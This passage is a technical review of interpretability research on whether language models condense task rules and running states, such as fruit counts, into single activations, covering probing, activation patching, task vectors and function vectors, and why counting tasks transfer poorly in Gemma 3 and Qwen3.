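# State tracking in language models and whether it is condensed into local task representations

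## What it means for a task or a state to be condensed into one activation

State tracking means computing a value that changes as a text goes on, such as the number of fruits named so far in a list, or the position of a ball after someone shuffles the cups covering it. Language models face such problems whenever a story moves an object from room to room or a program reassigns a variable. Other research asks how a language model represents a task it has just inferred from a few examples, and whether a single vector inside the network can encode the whole task. A researcher could then copy that vector into another prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind connected the two subjects in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025). They copied such vectors for fourteen simple tasks and suggested state tracking as a possible reason why two counting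 tasks transferred poorly.

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes their parts. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The MLP often supplies stored knowledge, such as the fact that a lime is a fruit.

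Both parts add their output to the vector already in place. Leaving out some scaling steps, the vector at one position after layer l is

h_l = h_(l-1) + attention output + MLP output.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, but the stream itself does no processing. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The value of the residual stream at one position and one layer is an activation, though the term also covers the values of other internal components.

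Attention in these models is causal, so a position can read only itself and earlier positions. In the notation of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), token i draws only on tokens j ≤ i. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there. This makes it the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) puts it. Depth also limits what a position can read. Attention in layer l reads what the other positions held after layer l-1, so a position in layer 10 cannot use a result that another position reaches in layer 20.

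### One query and four things a model might hold

In in-context learning, a model infers a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A k-shot prompt contains k solved examples before the test query, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Li and colleagues mark each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:", so the last token before the model's answer is a colon. In one of their tasks, the model has to count the fruit in a list, so the answer to the query "lime, newt, bunny" is "one". For simplicity, we assume that each of these three words is a single token.

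To get this right, a model might hold four things: the rule, which is to count the fruit; the facts that a lime is a fruit and that a newt and a bunny are not; a running count, which is one after "lime" and stays at one after "newt" and "bunny"; and the answer, the word "one".

One of these can change while another stays the same. The same facts can be used with other rules. In two of the other tasks in the set, the answer is the fruit itself or its position in the list, which here would be "lime" and "first". If the order of the items changes to "newt, bunny, lime", the running value becomes nought, nought, one, but the final answer is the same. The value is also distinct from the word that expresses it, since the fruit-counting examples spell out their numbers while a word-length task in the same set uses digits.

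Causal attention fixes the earliest position at which each of the four could be available.

| What the model might hold | In the example | Earliest possible position |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | count the fruit | the answer of the first solved example; nowhere in a zero-shot prompt |
| Item facts | lime is a fruit, newt and bunny are not | the position of each item |
| Running value | one, one, one | the position of each item, if the rule is already available |
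| Answer | "one" | "bunny"; the model needs it at the final colon |

These are the earliest possible points, and a model may do any of this later. One example rarely determines the rule. If the first example is "pear, plum, coyote" with the answer "two", the rule could be to count fruit or to count words that begin with p. Only a further example, such as "fig, snake, mole" with the answer "one", rules out the second reading. The answer is determined at "bunny" only if every list has three items. If lengths vary, the model cannot tell that the list is over until it reaches the line break.

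Only the running value depends on both the rule and the items. When "lime" appears in a zero-shot prompt, a model may well represent it as a fruit, because that helps predict many kinds of text, but starting a count of fruits there would not be particularly useful.

### State and state tracking

A state is a value that changes as the context proceeds and on which later answers depend. A state-tracking problem has a start state s_0, a sequence of updates a_1, a_2 and so on, and a transition rule f that gives each state from the one before:

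s_t = f(s_(t-1), a_t).

*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) uses chess as its test case and describes the same idea in terms of finite automata, with legal positions as states and moves as updates. The start state, the moves and the transition rule together determine the final state.

For the fruit count, s_0 is 0, each update is an item, and f adds one if the item is a fruit and otherwise leaves the count unchanged. For the cups, the state is the ball's position and each update swaps two cups. If the ball starts on the left and we swap the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, it ends on the right. If we make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends in the middle. The order of updates therefore matters for the cups but not for the count. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* distinguishes these two kinds of update: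 incrementing a variable needs only that variable's old value, while the generally harder kind, such as swapping two variables, makes each variable depend on the other.

The formula defines which value is correct, but a network need not work through the updates one at a time. With three items, attention at the final colon could collect all three item facts at once and the model could add them up there, and no position would ever hold "one so far". Permutations need not be composed one at a time either. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) defines the state of a set of reshuffled objects as the composition of every reshuffle so far, and a model could compose four reshuffles by composing the first pair and the last pair separately, then combining the results.

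A task's rule, the current value of its state and the computation that updates that value are three separate things to study. The rule determines s_0 and f, and the value is s_t. The computation is whatever the layers do to arrive at s_t, which may be very different from applying f step by step. Evidence about one settles little about the other two.

### Reading with a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a language model's activations while the model stays fixed. To look for the fruit count, a researcher would run the model on many lists, save the activation at a chosen position and layer for each list, label it with the correct count, fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If it predicts the count well on held-out lists, the count is linearly recoverable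 from that position and layer.

A probe may recover information from an activation that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target. As one safeguard, they describe a control task in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A large difference makes it less likely that the probe succeeded only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract; *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls such a failure poor evidence of absence.

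A linear probe can output the right count even when the model has not computed it. Suppose the activation at the final colon contains three separate item facts and no total. The probe can still get the count right, because a linear function can add three numbers. A control with random labels would not reveal that the probe had done the counting. Good accuracy in this case shows that the information needed for the count has reached the colon, but it does not show that the model has counted.

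### Inserting by patching

Researchers use patching to see what a model's activations cause, by replacing activations in one run with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which a researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, overwriting a selected activation with the saved one, and sees how the output changes.

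Take "lime, newt, bunny" as the clean query and "lime, pear, bunny" as the altered one, both after the same solved examples. The correct answers are "one" and "two". Copying an activation from the clean run into the altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer "one". Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. For the first direction a common score is the normalised logit difference. Let D be the log-probability of "one" minus the log-probability of "two". The score is then

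(D_patched - D_altered) / (D_clean - D_altered),

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration.

A component can pass a test of necessity and fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits. If the output needs both A and B, each is necessary, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, each is sufficient, and the output survives the removal of one because the other remains. The first circuit is relevant to counting. Suppose the answer needs both the rule at the final colon and running values at the item positions. In a prompt that lacks both, inserting an activation that contains the rule would fail, so the failure would not be evidence that the activation lacked the rule.

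What a patch tests depends on how the two prompts differ. In the example above, they share a rule but differ in one item, so a successful patch carries information about the items, the count or the answer. Testing for the rule requires a few-shot source prompt and a zero-shot destination prompt with a different query, such as "pear, plum, newt". If the output becomes "two", the activation carried the rule and the model applied it to the new items, whereas "one" means the activation carried the old answer. An activation that carries the rule in this way, taken from the last token before the answer, is called a task vector.

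Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use causal inference to distinguish probing from patching. A probe measures an association between an activation and a concept, while patching measures how changing the activation affects the output. A strong probing result is therefore not enough to claim that the activation affects the output. Patching can show that changing the activation changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the activation is the mechanism, or the only one.

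### Condensed, and the question that follows

From here on, a task or a state is condensed into an activation if the information can be read from that activation at a single position, and if inserting the activation into a prompt that lacks the information is enough to restore the behaviour. Reading alone is too weak a test, for the reasons just given. Restoration alone can also mislead. The answer to a three-item count is one of only four words, so a vector that only made number words likely would already produce some correct answers. The definition does not require the activation to be necessary for the behaviour, because a model may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere.

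This test applies to both rules and states. For states, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) formulates the hypothesis in terms of objects in boxes. Under this hypothesis, a fixed-length representation, such as the last token's residual stream, would encode the final contents of every box, whichever box the question is about. This requires more than having one box's contents available once that box has been named in the question.

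When a task needs state tracking, is the activation at one position enough to restore it? If not, is that because of the task, the model or the method?

The task could be responsible because of the order in which a transformer computes. An activation inserted at the final colon can influence only the later layers at that position and the text that follows. It cannot start a count at the earlier word "lime", so any value that the task requires at the item positions will be missing. The model could be responsible if another model, with different training or more layers, would gather the items and count them at the colon. The method could also be responsible. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Overwriting it at the colon therefore discards whatever the lower layers had already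 collected there about the new query, possibly including the item facts that the rule was meant to work on. Li, Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to condense the extra processing that counting requires or condense it in a form that the inserted vector does not reactivate.

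## How a task representation is taken from one token and reused

A failed transfer is only informative if the same method works on other tasks. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, introduced the method to test an idea about in-context learning. They proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. The layers up to some layer L turn the solved examples S into a vector θ, and the layers after L apply that vector to the query x:

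output = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S).

Here A is whatever the earlier layers compute and f is whatever the later layers compute. In an ordinary run the two stages are hard to separate, because attention at every layer can reach both the examples and the query. Hendel and colleagues separated them by taking θ from one prompt and inserting it into another with no examples.

### The procedure step by step

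Li and colleagues follow nearly the same procedure. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word.

1. Build a few-shot prompt. It contains, say, eight solved examples, such as "true" with the answer "false", followed by a dummy query such as "heavy". It ends at the colon after which the answer would come.
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the residual stream at that last colon after layer L. This is the task vector.
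3. Build a zero-shot prompt in the same format with a different query, such as "unlucky".
4. Run the model on the zero-shot prompt. At layer L, write the saved vector over the residual stream at the last colon, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Compare the output with the expected answer, "lucky". Li and colleagues accept only an exact match.

Restored accuracy is the share of correct outputs over many queries. Exact matching can mark acceptable opposites and translations as wrong, since a query may have several acceptable answers, but Li and colleagues grade the zero-shot, restored and few-shot outputs the same way, so the comparison between them is still fair.

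The dummy query keeps the real query's answer out of the saved activation, which might already contain "lucky" if the few-shot prompt ended with "unlucky". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, but performance was poor. The dummy gives less protection when a task has few possible answers. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model has to identify whether the fruit is first, second or third in a list. If the three positions are equally common, the dummy's answer will also be correct for the new query a third of the time, so a restored accuracy of one third would mean very little.

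The theory does not determine the layer L, so researchers find it by trial. For each model and task, Li and colleagues set aside 50 queries as a development set, tried a range of layers with eight-example prompts, and kept the layer with the highest restored accuracy. They then tested that layer on the remaining queries (462 for most tasks). If they had chosen and tested the layer on the same queries, its accuracy could have been partly luck. They tried only every third layer in the two smaller Gemma models and every sixth in the largest, so the best layer may be one they skipped.

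Middle layers work best in both studies. In an early layer, the activation at the last colon does not yet contain much information from the examples. In a late layer, few layers remain to process the new query, and the saved activation probably already represents the answer to the dummy query. *Where Does In-Context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* supports the first part of this explanation with a different method, preventing the model from attending to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. On translation and code generation, the models no longer needed to attend to the examples after a certain layer.

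### The first results

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters, all of which are now several generations old. The tasks included translating a word, naming a country's capital and giving the next letter of the alphabet. With inserted task vectors, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in view. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%.

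These averages hide large differences between models on the same task. On outputting the last letter in a list, restored accuracy was 1.00 in LLaMA 7B but 0.70 in LLaMA 13B and 0.64 in LLaMA 30B, although all three models scored above 0.9 with examples. So the 2023 results already showed that poor transfer does not necessarily mean that the task is hard for the model or that a single vector cannot encode it.

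In a further experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. With examples that asked for the last item of a list and a vector for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector can therefore override examples that the model can still attend to, which is stronger evidence than success on an empty prompt, where no examples conflict with the vector.

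### Adding instead of overwriting

Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer that each move information between positions. To find out which heads carry the task, they first averaged each head's output at the last token over many few-shot prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. The effect of a head is

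P(correct answer with the head replaced) - P(correct answer without the replacement).

Averaging this over prompts and tasks ranks the heads. Todd and colleagues kept the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task. At test time, the researchers add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

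On six tasks with no examples in the prompt, the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. The researchers only used queries that the model could answer correctly with ten examples, so these percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovered. Adding the average of the whole residual stream, instead of the selected heads, raised accuracy to only 9.5%. Much of the residual stream at that token therefore seems not to help with the task, or to interfere with it.

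Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both methods as one operation on the activation h, with v as the inserted vector:

h ← αh + λv.

A task vector uses α = 0 and λ = 1, so it replaces the existing activation. A function vector uses α = 1, usually with λ = 1, so it keeps what earlier layers had collected about the new query. Function vectors would therefore seem better for a task such as counting.

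Neither method works on every model. Da Silva and colleagues tried them on up to 36 models from 14 families, using opposites, past tenses, capitals and translations. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse, even though the researchers searched all layers for the best place to insert the vector. Li and colleagues found that function vectors restored tasks in their Qwen3 models but not in Gemma 3. They suspect that the vector is too weak in Gemma 3 compared with the growing size of the residual stream. These tasks were easy for the models, so a failed insertion alone is weak evidence about how a model represents a task.

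### Selecting a task and carrying it out

If the model answers "unlucky" with "lucky" after the insertion, it must have produced that word using its own weights, because neither the eight example pairs of opposites nor the dummy query contained it. The inserted activation is sufficient to select the task, and the remaining layers carry it out. Todd and colleagues likewise write that a function vector triggers a procedure but does not itself perform the task. They also found that the effect drops sharply when they add the vector in late layers, which is expected if later layers still have to perform the task.

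*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) adds evidence from 12 tasks and six models. Nadaf built function vectors more simply, by subtracting the average activation on zero-shot prompts from the average on few-shot prompts. The vectors worked best on tasks a model could already do fairly well without them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. On naming a word's category, accuracy with the vector was 0.085 in base Llama 3.1 8B and 0.902 in base Gemma 2 9B. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

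That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not test it cleanly. Every prompt in Nadaf's study named the task, for example "The opposite of X is", so the vector was never the model's only source of information about what to do. Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which tends to make the method look better than it is. The argument from the missing word "lucky" does not depend on either choice.

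How the later layers use the vector is less clear, and Hendel and colleagues say that they do not explain it. Yang and colleagues trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them, and report in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) that the later layers act on an inserted vector in a largely linear way. These layers rotate a vector inserted early towards directions that favour the relevant answers, and mostly rescale one inserted late. This does not explain how the model would apply a rule to several items in turn.

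A successful insertion also does not show that the model depends on the last colon when the prompt includes examples. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, tested this by altering the colon's activation in five middle layers of an ordinary few-shot run. They altered it along the three directions in which a linear formula could best predict the answer token from the query and the colon. Three older models changed their answers in at least 96% of trials. An instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B did so in 70% of trials on naming an athlete's sport and 72% on capitals, but only 9% on naming the company behind a product. Changes of the same size in three other directions altered at most a quarter of the answers in any model. The colon therefore matters in most of these cases, but a changed answer does not show whether the alteration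 disturbed the rule or the information about the query.

### Fourteen tasks in newer models

Li and colleagues wanted to know when a transferable activation forms as a model reads more examples. They used the base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the experiments on Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their fourteen simple tasks are:

- giving a word's opposite, a country's capital, a French translation, or the company that makes a product;
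- picking out the colour or the fruit from a list that otherwise contains animals;
- choosing the first, middle or last of five words;
- giving the number of letters in a word;
- counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three;
- giving the position of the colour or the fruit in a list of three.

They extracted task vectors from prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples and compared the restored accuracy with the model's accuracy when it could read the same number of examples. The baseline was zero-shot accuracy. They kept the layer that had worked best with eight examples, and choosing a new layer for each number of examples made little difference.

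In Gemma, restored accuracy rose with the number of examples on 12 of the 14 tasks, all except the two counting tasks. An earlier version of the paper listed only 11 successes, with choosing the middle of five words as a third exception, so there is no sharp line between the tasks that transfer and those that do not. On the successful tasks, the ratio of restored accuracy to few-shot accuracy stayed fairly stable as both increased.

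This stable ratio is the main evidence that the colon's activation combines several examples. If the vector reflected only the most recent example, a prompt with 32 examples would produce no better a vector than a prompt with one. Vectors from different sets of examples for the same task also became more alike as the prompts got longer, as expected if extra examples remove doubt about the rule and average out the peculiarities of individual words.

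Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, also found that task vectors recover much of the benefit of examples on easy tasks, such as translation and converting text to capital letters, but fixed vectors fail on tasks whose output depends on finer details of the input.

### Where the task can be decoded and where it can be restored

Besides the last colon, all prompts in Li and colleagues' format share a "Q", a colon after it, a line break before the answer, and an "A" in each question. They ran two tests at each of these tokens. They trained a linear classifier to identify the prompt's task from the activation, and they copied the activation to the same token of a zero-shot prompt to see whether it restored the task. For the second test, they searched for the best layer separately at each token.

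| Token | Can a classifier identify the task? | Does the activation restore the task at the same token? |
|---|---|---|
| "Q" | Almost always | Rarely in Gemma, sometimes in Qwen3 |
| Colon after "Q" | Almost always | Rarely |
| Line break before "A" | Almost always | Rarely |
| "A" | Almost always | Rarely |
| Colon after "A" | Almost always | On most tasks |

Neither test succeeds before the model has read one complete example. After that, the classifier can identify the task at nearly every format token in the middle and late layers, while activations that restore the task appear almost only at the colon before an answer. These activations do not build up gradually from token to token. The ability to restore the task is mostly gone at the next "Q" and returns at the next colon before an answer. Li and colleagues call this pattern "just-in-time". They think the few successes at other tokens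 probably occur when the answer begins with the first word of the query, which the model can copy.

A classifier might identify a task from its vocabulary without any information about the rule, because prompts about French translation contain French words and prompts about capitals contain countries. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as choosing the first, middle or last of five words, or reversing a list, and accuracy remained high. The lengths of the lists and answers still differ between some of these tasks, but they divide the nine tasks into only five groups, so a classifier that used only these lengths could identify at most five tasks in nine on average. To tell "choose the first" from "choose the last", a classifier needs information about how the answers relate to the lists.

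This makes it likely that the activations contain information about the rule well before the answer, yet they do not restore the task. The model may be unable to use the information in that form. Or the information may be usable at the last colon, but later positions do not retrieve it from a token such as "Q". Copying an activation from "Q" to "Q" cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Li and colleagues partly separated them by moving activations between different tokens. They left out queries whose first word was the answer, to exclude copying. In a zero-shot prompt, they replaced the activation at the last colon with the one from the colon after "Q". This partly restored some tasks, so some usable information about the task is present before the model reads the new query. They also copied the effective vector from the last colon to other tokens. In Qwen3, this restored tasks from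 several of these positions, so later positions can retrieve a task from there if the vector is good enough. The results varied by task and model, so the contrast in the table is a matter of degree.

They then tested whether the classifier relies on the same information at different tokens. In the largest Gemma model, they trained it on layer 29 at the other format tokens and tested it on unseen prompts at the colon before the answer. On list operations such as reversing three words, it identified the task correctly in about 75% of cases, or 81% when the training data left out the colon after "Q". Chance among these tasks would be about 6%. On the other tasks it was always correct. The model therefore appears to represent a task's identity in much the same way at tokens that restore the task and at tokens that do not.

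The activation at the last colon seems to hold the information that identifies the task partly apart from the information that restores it. Li and colleagues kept only the 20 directions in which the activations at that colon vary most. The classifier's accuracy then fell from about 75% to 35% on list operations but stayed at 100% on the other tasks. For list operations, much of the identifying information therefore lies outside these directions. This result comes from one layer of one model, and the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that restore the task, but it fits the view that the two kinds of information only partly overlap.

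*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between encoding and use in a quite different experiment. Models read a long sequence of unrelated words produced by a random walk on a hidden grid, with one word for each square. Their activations gradually came to reflect the grid, so that words on neighbouring squares had similar vectors. When the models had to continue the walk directly, they reliably gave the word for a neighbouring square. When the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, they often failed, although their activations reflected the grid just as well.

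Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response, and Li and colleagues use the same word for task identity. The word fits less well at the colon after "Q", where moving the activation can partly restore a task. For the two counting tasks, a classifier's success would be weak evidence that the representation it decodes affects the response. Li and colleagues report that the classifier trained at the other tokens was always correct on tasks with a single output, which would include counting fruit. The model can therefore represent that a prompt is about counting even where the inserted vector does not make it count.

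## The counting tasks that did not transfer

The two tasks that failed in Gemma are counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. For example, the colour count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". The Gemma models got better at both tasks as Li and colleagues added examples to the prompt, so they could infer the tasks in context. But even task vectors taken from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the same model had with those examples in its prompt. This was true of both tasks in all three sizes of Gemma.

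Li and colleagues plot the restored accuracy for each task without listing the values, so this threshold of one half is the most exact result they state. For a task with few possible answers, the threshold is close to the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% with 32 examples, so its vector fails if it restores less than 40%. If the only answers are "one", "two" and "three", and they are equally common, a model that always answers "two" will be right 33% of the time. A restored accuracy just under the threshold could therefore involve no counting, and an accuracy just above it would be little better as evidence of counting.

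### The count starts again with every query

A 32-example prompt contains 33 lists, including the query. Each list has its own count, which starts at zero and cannot go above three. Across examples, the model only has to gather evidence about the rule, such as whether to count fruits or words that begin with p. The twelve tasks that transferred in Gemma also require a model to gather such evidence. So if state tracking explains the failure, the state is the count within one short query.

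One could also write prompts in which the answers depend on earlier examples. For instance, each answer could be the total number of fruits so far, so "lime, newt, bunny" has the answer "one", and if "pear, plum, coyote" comes next, its answer is "three". A vector from the end of this prompt would have to contain both the rule and the current total, so inserting it would directly test whether a model condenses a state. No published insertion experiment seems to have used few-shot prompts of this kind.

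Two recent papers come close. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) uses a behavioural test to check whether models can infer from earlier examples how each step in a series of interactions depends on the previous ones, rather than just matching how often each outcome occurs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) inserts vectors into transformers trained on Markov sequences, where a table of probabilities (the rule) determines the next symbol from the current one (the state). The experiment copies a task vector from sequence A into sequence B and compares the model's output with the prediction from A's table and B's current symbol. This separates the rule from the state cleanly, but the state is simply the latest symbol in the text, so the model does not have to track anything.

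### Finding one item and combining several

The most useful comparison is with the task of giving the position of the fruit in a list, where "pear, coyote, capybara" has the answer "first". As in the counting task, the model has to tell which words are fruits in lists that mix fruits with animals, and the lists are the same length. Vectors for this task did transfer in Gemma, so the model can identify the fruit in a query with no examples before it and use that information once the vector is inserted. Its failure to count is therefore unlikely to come from not knowing which words are fruits.

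Counting is the only one of these tasks in which the answer combines information from several items. In the position task, the list contains only one fruit, so the model can find it and report its place. The model can choose the fruit itself in the same way, and it can choose the middle word of five by finding the word at that place.

Attention is well suited to finding one item. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads from other positions. If we ignore all tokens except the three items, the output is

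a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3, where a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1.

Here v_i is the information at item i and a_i is the weight on it. If there is one fruit and the head puts all its weight there, later layers receive that fruit's word or position. If there are two fruits and the head puts half its weight on each, the part of the output that represents "fruit" is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as with one fruit, so the count is lost. The head could instead put a third of its weight on each of the three items. The part representing "fruit" would then be n/3 for n fruits, and a later MLP could turn 1/3 into "one" and 2/3 into "two".

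A single head can contribute to a count, but it has to attend to the animals as well, and a later layer has to convert the result. An inserted vector plausibly triggers the simpler operation more reliably. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Heads in real models also attend to other tokens, which gives them further ways to count.

The word-length task also transferred, although its answers are numbers (the answer for "negotiate" is "9"). The model receives tokens rather than letters, and it may have learned the length of a common word as a fact about that word. The result therefore shows that a vector can make a model answer with the right number in a task that may not require counting.

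Based on these comparisons, the difficulty most likely comes from combining several items, but the evidence is thin. The two counting tasks have the same list length, kind of answer and rule apart from the category, so they are not really independent. A task that requires combining several items without counting them, such as saying whether a list contains two words of the same category, would help show whether the difficulty is with counting or combining.

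### Failures that do not involve state tracking

In Qwen3, four of the fourteen tasks failed by the same standard. Their vectors from 32-example prompts recovered no more than half of the few-shot accuracy in any of the three model sizes. Two were the counting tasks, and the others were translating an English word into French and choosing the first of five words.

Neither task requires the model to update a value. To choose the first word, it can ignore the other four. Choosing the middle or last word seems at least as hard, but neither is on the list of failures, so at least one size of Qwen3 passed on each.

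Hendel and colleagues' 2023 results include a similar case that would count as a failure by Li and colleagues' standard. For English to French translation in Pythia 2.8B, restored accuracy was 0.28, compared with 0.60 with examples. In LLaMA 13B, the figures for the same task were 0.70 and 0.84. Restored accuracy in Pythia 2.8B was much higher for French to English, at 0.64 compared with 0.82 with examples. It reached 0.96 for giving the first letter in a list, which is nearly the same task as choosing the first word. Whether a simple task transfers therefore depends a lot on the model, even when there is no state to track.

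So one cannot infer from a failed transfer that a task involves state tracking. But the counting tasks fail in both model families and at all six sizes, while French and choosing the first word fail only in Qwen3. The counting result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but it could still be peculiar to the method, since Li and colleagues extracted and inserted all the vectors in the same way.

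### What happens in a patched run

Suppose the zero-shot query is "lime, pear, bunny", the correct answer is "two", and the researcher inserts a vector for counting fruits at layer L.

1. At "lime", every layer of the model computes its output from that word and the text before it. There are no examples, so nothing in the prompt indicates that fruits matter. The same is true at "pear" and "bunny".
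2. At the last colon, the layers up to L collect some information about the query, again without knowing the rule.
3. The researcher overwrites the colon's activation after layer L. The information from step 2 disappears from that position, and the vector takes its place.
4. In the layers above L, attention at the colon can read the activations at "lime", "pear" and "bunny". It cannot change them.
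5. The model produces its answer from the colon's activation after the last layer.

The item positions come before the colon and cannot attend to it, so the model can combine the rule with the items only at the colon. To count the fruits, it must use the layers that remain at that position.

In an ordinary few-shot run, by contrast, the solved examples come before the query. "Lime" can attend to them from the first layers on, so the model could mark it as a word to count, or keep a running value of one, two, two at the three items. Much of the counting might then be done before the model has to produce the answer at the colon, which is not possible in a patched run.

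When the answer depends on one fact about one object, it does not seem to matter that the model has processed the query without the rule. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took vectors from text examples such as "Greece" with the answer "Athens" and inserted them into prompts that contained only an image. The six tasks included naming a capital and giving the colour of a food. Average accuracy was 51% in Idefics2, a model that handles both images and text. It was only 18% when the text examples were in the prompt instead, even though the image positions could then attend to them.

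The number of layers left after the insertion is not obviously a problem either, but which layers are left might be. In the largest Gemma model, the best layer for insertion was most often layer 29, about halfway up, so around thirty layers were left. Nadaf found that when the answer could be decoded from the activations at all, it first appeared 10 to 25 layers after the best insertion layer. This seems like enough depth to add up three items. However, if the heads that normally collect the items' categories are in layer 20, for example, they cannot run again after an insertion at layer 29.

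### Is the procedure in the vector?

Li and colleagues suggest that even simple tasks with some state tracking may rely on computation spread over several tokens and layers. Restoring such a task might require intervening on several components during the run. If so, the counting procedure is not condensed at the colon, and no method of inserting the colon's activation would be enough.

Dai and Fan (2026) provide some support for this from ordinary counting in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave six open-weight models long lists of identical items and altered the internal representation of the count. Shifting it at every item position from the middle layers on changed the answer in three of the models, while shifting it only at the final token had almost no effect. If Gemma counts fruits in a similar way, the last colon in a few-shot run would only have to read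 a count already built up at the item positions. The vector might then contain something like "report the count", which would be useless in a prompt where no position holds a count. However, models may not treat three different words like dozens of identical ones, and shifting the count at the item positions did not change the answer in the other three models.

The whole rule could also be condensed into the vector but arrive too late, because the model needs it at the item positions. A classifier can identify the counting tasks from the activation at the colon, but that may only show that the activation contains a label for the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an inserted vector acts like a single representative example. Even if that is right, the items can't attend to the vector as they can to a real example, which comes before them.

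Patching only the last colon cannot show whether the vector lacks the counting procedure or supplies it too late, because the model would give the same wrong answers in both cases. A better test is to insert the vector at the colon after "Q", before the items, so that the items could attend to it in the layers above the insertion. If the model then counted correctly, the vector must have contained the procedure, and the original patch would have failed because it came after the items. If the model still failed, we would not learn much, because a vector taken from one colon may not work at the other.

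Li and colleagues copied vectors from the last colon to other tokens, including the colon after "Q", but they do not discuss counting separately. The counting tasks would be the most interesting part of that experiment for understanding state tracking.

### Does overwriting remove something the model needs?

Overwriting the colon's activation may also erase information about the new query that the model needs to count. Li and colleagues suggest that adding a vector instead might avoid this.

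The counting tasks still did poorly in Qwen3 with function vectors, which used attention heads selected separately for each task, from 16 heads in the smallest model to 64 in the largest. Function vectors did not work on any task in Gemma 3, so they provide no evidence either way for the models in the main experiment.

The Qwen3 result makes it unlikely that erasure is the only problem. The position task also suggests this, because the model had to find the fruit after the insertion had overwritten whatever information the colon held. Gemma could evidently collect that information again from the item positions.

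Still, erasure could matter more for counting. If the heads that collect every item's category run in the layers below L, while the heads that locate a single fruit run above it, overwriting would damage the count but not the position. Inserting the vector in an earlier layer would avoid this, but the earlier activation may not yet contain the rule. In a few-shot run, the model can collect the rule and the items in the same layers, whereas in a patched run it has to finish collecting the rule before it starts on the items.

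The failure of function vectors also has another possible explanation. Because a function vector includes only the selected heads, it may preserve the information about the query and yet lack some of the information about the rule. One could avoid both problems by replacing only part of the activation:

h_new = h + P(v - h),

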